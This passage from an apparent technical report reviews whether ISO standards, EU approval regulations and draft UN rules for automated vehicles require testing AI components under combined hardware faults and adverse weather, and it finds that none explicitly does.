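ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. According to ISO, its scope includes inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. This covers both a network that performs poorly in fog and one with a flipped bit, but the scope does not mention testing the two together.

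ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), gives engineers a common way to describe operating conditions, which would help a team define "rain" in the same way in every report. It applies mainly to cars that can drive themselves in some conditions, and developers can use it in safety cases. However, ISO states that the standard does not cover basic test procedures for operating conditions, so a team cannot cite it as requiring tests that combine these conditions with faults.

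The published scopes of these four standards therefore do not explicitly require combined tests, although their detailed clauses may give a manufacturer reasons to run them. Su and colleagues show that such tests are possible with a framework that combines faults, including bit flips, with different weather and light. In their demonstration, they blocked part of a simulated camera's view instead of corrupting weights, and they give no failure rates.

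### What the EU rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's main technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. They apply to vehicles that drive within a set area or along a set route, and to cars that park themselves. The EU has begun to lift a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, starting with automated parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for automated parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h.

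The 2022 regulation requires tests with faults and tests in different environmental conditions, but it does not explicitly require both at once. Testers must check how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any individual unit by feeding in the signals that the faulty unit would produce. For a neural network, this could mean replacing its output with a wrong path instead of corrupting a weight. Another rule allows but does not require testers to introduce errors and bring the vehicle to the limits of its operating conditions.

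An approval authority could still argue that combined tests are necessary. The manufacturer has to consider foreseeable failures within the operational design domain and show that the vehicle is safely controlled in conditions the tests did not cover. If the domain includes heavy rain, a fault test on a dry track is weak evidence for that claim.

The regulation also supports several of the reporting requirements above. Authorities must record the test settings in enough detail for others to trace and repeat the set-up, and testers must confirm whether the system was fault-free or had the intended fault. The application form has an entry for the uncertainty of the results. The model assessment report has separate sections for tests with and without failures, each with a space for the test conditions, so a manufacturer could report the same weather in both.

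The regulation gives an indicative safety target of 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation. The first estimate in the worked example, 1.4 × 10^−10 hazards per hour, is about 700 times lower, and most hazards do not kill anyone. But the target covers deaths from all causes, so memory faults can use up only a small part of it. The most pessimistic correction for long drives would raise the estimate to nearly a fifth of the target.

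### The UN rules, due in January 2027

The global rules that the UN forum approved in June 2026 are not yet in force. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that they would take effect in January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified the participating countries of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. The draft will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months.

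The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars on the road than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A companion regulation, summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. UNECE also reports that an amendment proposed in June would make them document the limitations of each simulator. A manufacturer that used CARLA would then have to disclose, for example, that rain in the simulator does not make the road slippery.

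UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers how vehicles should perform in normal, critical and failure situations. Its published summary does not mention combining a hardware fault with bad weather. Because the rules leave so much to the safety case, this combination will probably be tested only if the manufacturer plans it or an assessor asks for it.
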